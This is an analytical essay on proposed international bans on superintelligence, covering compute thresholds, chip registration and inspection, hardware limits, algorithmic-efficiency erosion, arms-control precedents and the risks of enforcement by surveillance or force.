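The most detailed proposal for a ban on superintelligence is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. Under it, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would treat training runs differently depending on their size.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Anyone may go ahead |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
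| Above 10²⁴ | Nobody may do it |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the agreement | Nobody may do it |

The upper limit is low compared with the computation used for recent models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows where the danger begins. People could keep using existing models, and officials could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

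Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into a registered facility within 120 days. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would watch how people used the chips, with the help of cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors couldn't tell whether someone was training a forbidden model, the chips would have to be switched off.

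The table below uses estimates from the draft to show how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the upper limit and how easily inspectors could find them.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Can inspectors find it? | When officials expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably | Day 1 |
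| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | With difficulty | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty | Year 2 |

The draft's main text gives states 120 days to register the smallest clusters, but its timetable for this runs into the second year. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are more worrying, because they could pass the limit within weeks or months and might stay hidden. Passing the limit wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, though, since the limit is well below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train, 1,000 chips would need more than three years.

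The draft would also ban or closely supervise research on better general training methods, on training one model across many sites, and on faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them. They concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan, because people can develop new ideas without using enough electricity to be noticed.

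### Who inspects the inspectors' governments?

A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council that approves these inspections would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree. Each could block an inspection of its own territory, so the right to inspect would be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat. A refusal would still look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies.

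The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also allows challenge inspections. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

Responses to a breach would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a state with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would have to use no more force than necessary, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The same measures would apply to countries that never signed or that withdrew. The council would review each attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

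### Building the limit into the chip

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It would rely more on the hardware and less on inspectors, combining technical limits on chips, a system for tracking chips and their buyers, and legal controls on production and exports. Cloud companies would also have to check the identity of large customers, as banks do. Violators could lose their licences, chips or access to suppliers. The proposal contains no limits on research, so it covers improvements in algorithms less fully than the draft agreement does.

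Much of this needs technology that isn't ready.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence | Within a year | The quick version relies on the chip's built-in software, which skilled attackers could alter |
| Limits on networking | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Under a year | New training methods need much less communication between chips |
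| Model locking | Encrypt a model so that nobody can release it without approval | 1 to 5 years | Its developer could still misuse it |
| Sealed supervisor | Put a second processor beside the chip to watch it and enforce limits | Several years | Nobody has built one that is ready for use |

These estimates date from 2025 or earlier and assume that somebody does the work. Scher and colleagues would also like chips that report on their own use. They cite an estimate that a secure version would take two to five years to develop, but had seen little progress towards it.

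Governments could start carrying out the draft agreement without secure chips, because satellites, sales records and human inspectors already exist. But until the chips arrived, inspectors would have to be in the data centres at all times, which countries might accept for a year or two but resent if it lasted for decades. The pause button depends much more on new hardware. Neither plan includes a way to prove that a developer has deleted a model.

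### How long would a threshold last?

The main technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take 10²⁴/3², or about 1.1 × 10²³, after two years. If C is the number of operations that a capability takes today, L is the legal limit and g is the yearly gain, the capability falls below the limit after

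t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

years. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and the limit is 10²⁴, a threefold gain leaves 4.2 years.

Published estimates of g vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly gain of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a 3.5-fold gain from METR's time horizons, though it uses data from only two families of models. The highest estimate Barnett cites is 60-fold.

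| Yearly gain | Operations needed in two years for what takes 10²⁴ today | Time until a 10²⁶ capability fits under a limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.9 years |
| 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 3.5-fold | 8.2 × 10²² | 3.7 years |
| 6.3-fold | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

So the same threshold might last one year or eight. Regulators could lower it as algorithms improve, but lowering it tenfold adds only 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and under seven months if they improve 60-fold. Slowing algorithmic research would add far more time. If limits on research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the threshold in the example would last 11 years instead of four. This is why the draft agreement restricts research, although Scher and colleagues call doing so "controversial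 and normally a bad idea".

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Another breakthrough of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4, and regulators might get no warning of it.

There is some evidence that thresholds would last longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones. If future improvements are similar, a limit on computing power would also reduce the benefit developers get from better algorithms. But the 88% is an extrapolation, and the next important idea might work just as well on small computers.

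To revise a threshold, a regulator has to measure progress as it happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both as the fall in computing power needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of computing power. The regulator could use the first measure to decide how quickly to lower the threshold, and the second to estimate what legal models could do if the threshold stayed the same. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model uses less computing power to match earlier results on a broad set of tests. That would work for a while, but eventually the threshold would be so low that inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

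### Chips and models already in circulation

A restriction would also have to deal with chips that governments have lost track of. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to reach the draft's upper limit in 12 days. Registering 99% of the world's chips might therefore not be enough, because the risk depends on how many chips remain hidden.

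The problem of tracking chips already sold should shrink with time if governments control new production, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. Whistleblowers would also help, since a large secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers.

Models whose developers have published their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are harder to control, because anyone can copy them. So the draft agreement lets people run existing models and limits only how much further they may train them. But 16 H100 chips, which nobody would monitor, could use up the allowance of 10²³ operations in about 73 days, so this limit would depend partly on people's honesty. That may be tolerable for the models of 2025, which Scher and colleagues don't consider catastrophically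 dangerous.

### Is AI more like uranium or anthrax?

Arms control has both failed and partly succeeded at detecting and stopping breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided no inspectors, and the secret Soviet programme that violated it grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

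The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and a large inspection system. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. It has uncovered secret work in Iran and found false declarations by North Korea. But in the 1980s Iraq hid a weapons programme from the agency, whose inspectors mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

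The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, but inspections are only part of the reason the number is low. Bombs are also hard to make, and powerful countries have put a lot of pressure on others not to make them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Large, unusual plants | Laboratories that look like ordinary ones | Huge clusters for training, a few chips for running a model |
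| Copying | Nobody can copy enriched uranium | Germs multiply | Anyone with a model can copy it at once |
| Evidence | Radioactive traces that can last for years | Few traces, and easy to explain away | Heat and power use during training, but little afterwards |
| Peaceful uses | Mainly electricity and medicine | Medicine, farming and research | Almost every industry |

Training a frontier model is currently like enriching uranium, because it takes rare equipment and a lot of electricity. A finished model is more like a germ, because a small group can store, copy and use it almost anywhere. As algorithms improve, training will also become easier for small groups. Nuclear-style inspection therefore suits AI best while training still takes large clusters and before anybody has trained a dangerous model.

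A single failure might matter more with AI than with either of these. The world has lived with nine nuclear states, partly because they deter each other. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If they are right, an inspection system with the nuclear treaty's record would not be good enough to enforce a permanent ban.

### What could enforcement itself do?

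Enforcement could be dangerous even if it worked. Governments would keep lists of researchers, question them about their work and punish some for publishing ideas. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers if developers learned to train large models across many small sites. A government that already spies on its critics would find these powers useful for other purposes.

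Scher and colleagues reply that continuing without a restriction is worse for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history, with little to stop them from keeping it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict some research and carry out extensive surveillance. They would limit the new enforcement powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control between countries and making their use public.

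This reply is convincing only to someone who expects controllable superintelligence fairly soon. If it is fifty years away, the surveillance would begin now to prevent a tyranny that might never come. The precedents also support the reply less than they seem to, because laws on nuclear secrets affect few people, whereas millions of programmers know something about AI. Still, most of the draft's monitoring concerns data centres, and a rule about where a company keeps 10,000 chips poses less of a threat to privacy than the limits on research do.

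Using force is more dangerous still. In Butler's novel, the people who banned machines won a civil war by inventing new weapons, and a modern ban might start a war between countries that already have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges in about 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for stopping a dangerous project, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China are the countries best placed to build superintelligence, and neither could safely bomb the other's data centres.

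The draft tries to reduce this danger by stating in advance when an attack would be legitimate. Countries that signed would promise not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression. Scher and colleagues think that clear threats deter violations and so make attacks less likely. Clear rules would probably prevent some misunderstandings, but a country that never signed has made no such promise, and one that did might break it after losing a hundred-billion-dollar data centre. Barnett worries instead that leaders might be unwilling to use force, in which case the threat would not deter violations.

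A false accusation could also be disastrous. Training leaves little evidence, so a government might have to either risk bombing a harmless data centre or risk allowing a forbidden project to finish. The choice would be easier if inspectors could enter the site quickly, which is a good reason to prefer an agreement with strong inspections and weak penalties to one with weak inspections and strong penalties.

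### Does enforcement have to be perfect?

Imperfect enforcement is a serious problem for a permanent ban, because many groups might try to break it. Suppose inspectors stop nine out of ten secret projects, and each project's success is independent of the others'. If only one group tries, it has a 10% chance of succeeding. If five try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If twenty try over several decades, it is 88%.

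The precautionary argument, however, requires only that restriction make the danger much less likely. With the values used earlier for a secret breach, and a 10% chance that machines prove uncontrollable, restriction has the higher expected value as long as the chance of a successful breach is below about 25%. To keep it below that, inspectors would need a 75% chance of stopping a secret project if there was one, a 91% chance of stopping each if there were three, and a 97% chance if there were ten. Only someone who follows maximin needs perfect enforcement, since she considers just the worst case.

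Restrictions can also slow secret projects by limiting their supply of chips, and a longer project is more likely to be noticed. If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, and the cluster needs 3.2 years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, its chance of staying hidden that long is about 32%. If training efficiency then tripled each year for two years, an equally capable model would take only 130 days to train, and the chance of staying hidden would rise to about 88%, even with equally effective inspectors.

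Partial enforcement therefore works best for a limited time. It also works better against companies than against powerful states, because companies depend on suppliers, banks and courts that governments control.

The most dangerous enforcement measures are mainly needed to stop the breaches that milder measures miss. Inspectors could monitor the largest data centres without watching home computers or threatening air strikes, and this would make most large secret projects slower and more expensive. A government that wants ten years for safety research could accept the remaining breaches if efficiency gains were slow enough, but one that wants a permanent ban would need more surveillance and more threats of force as the computers needed to break the ban got smaller.
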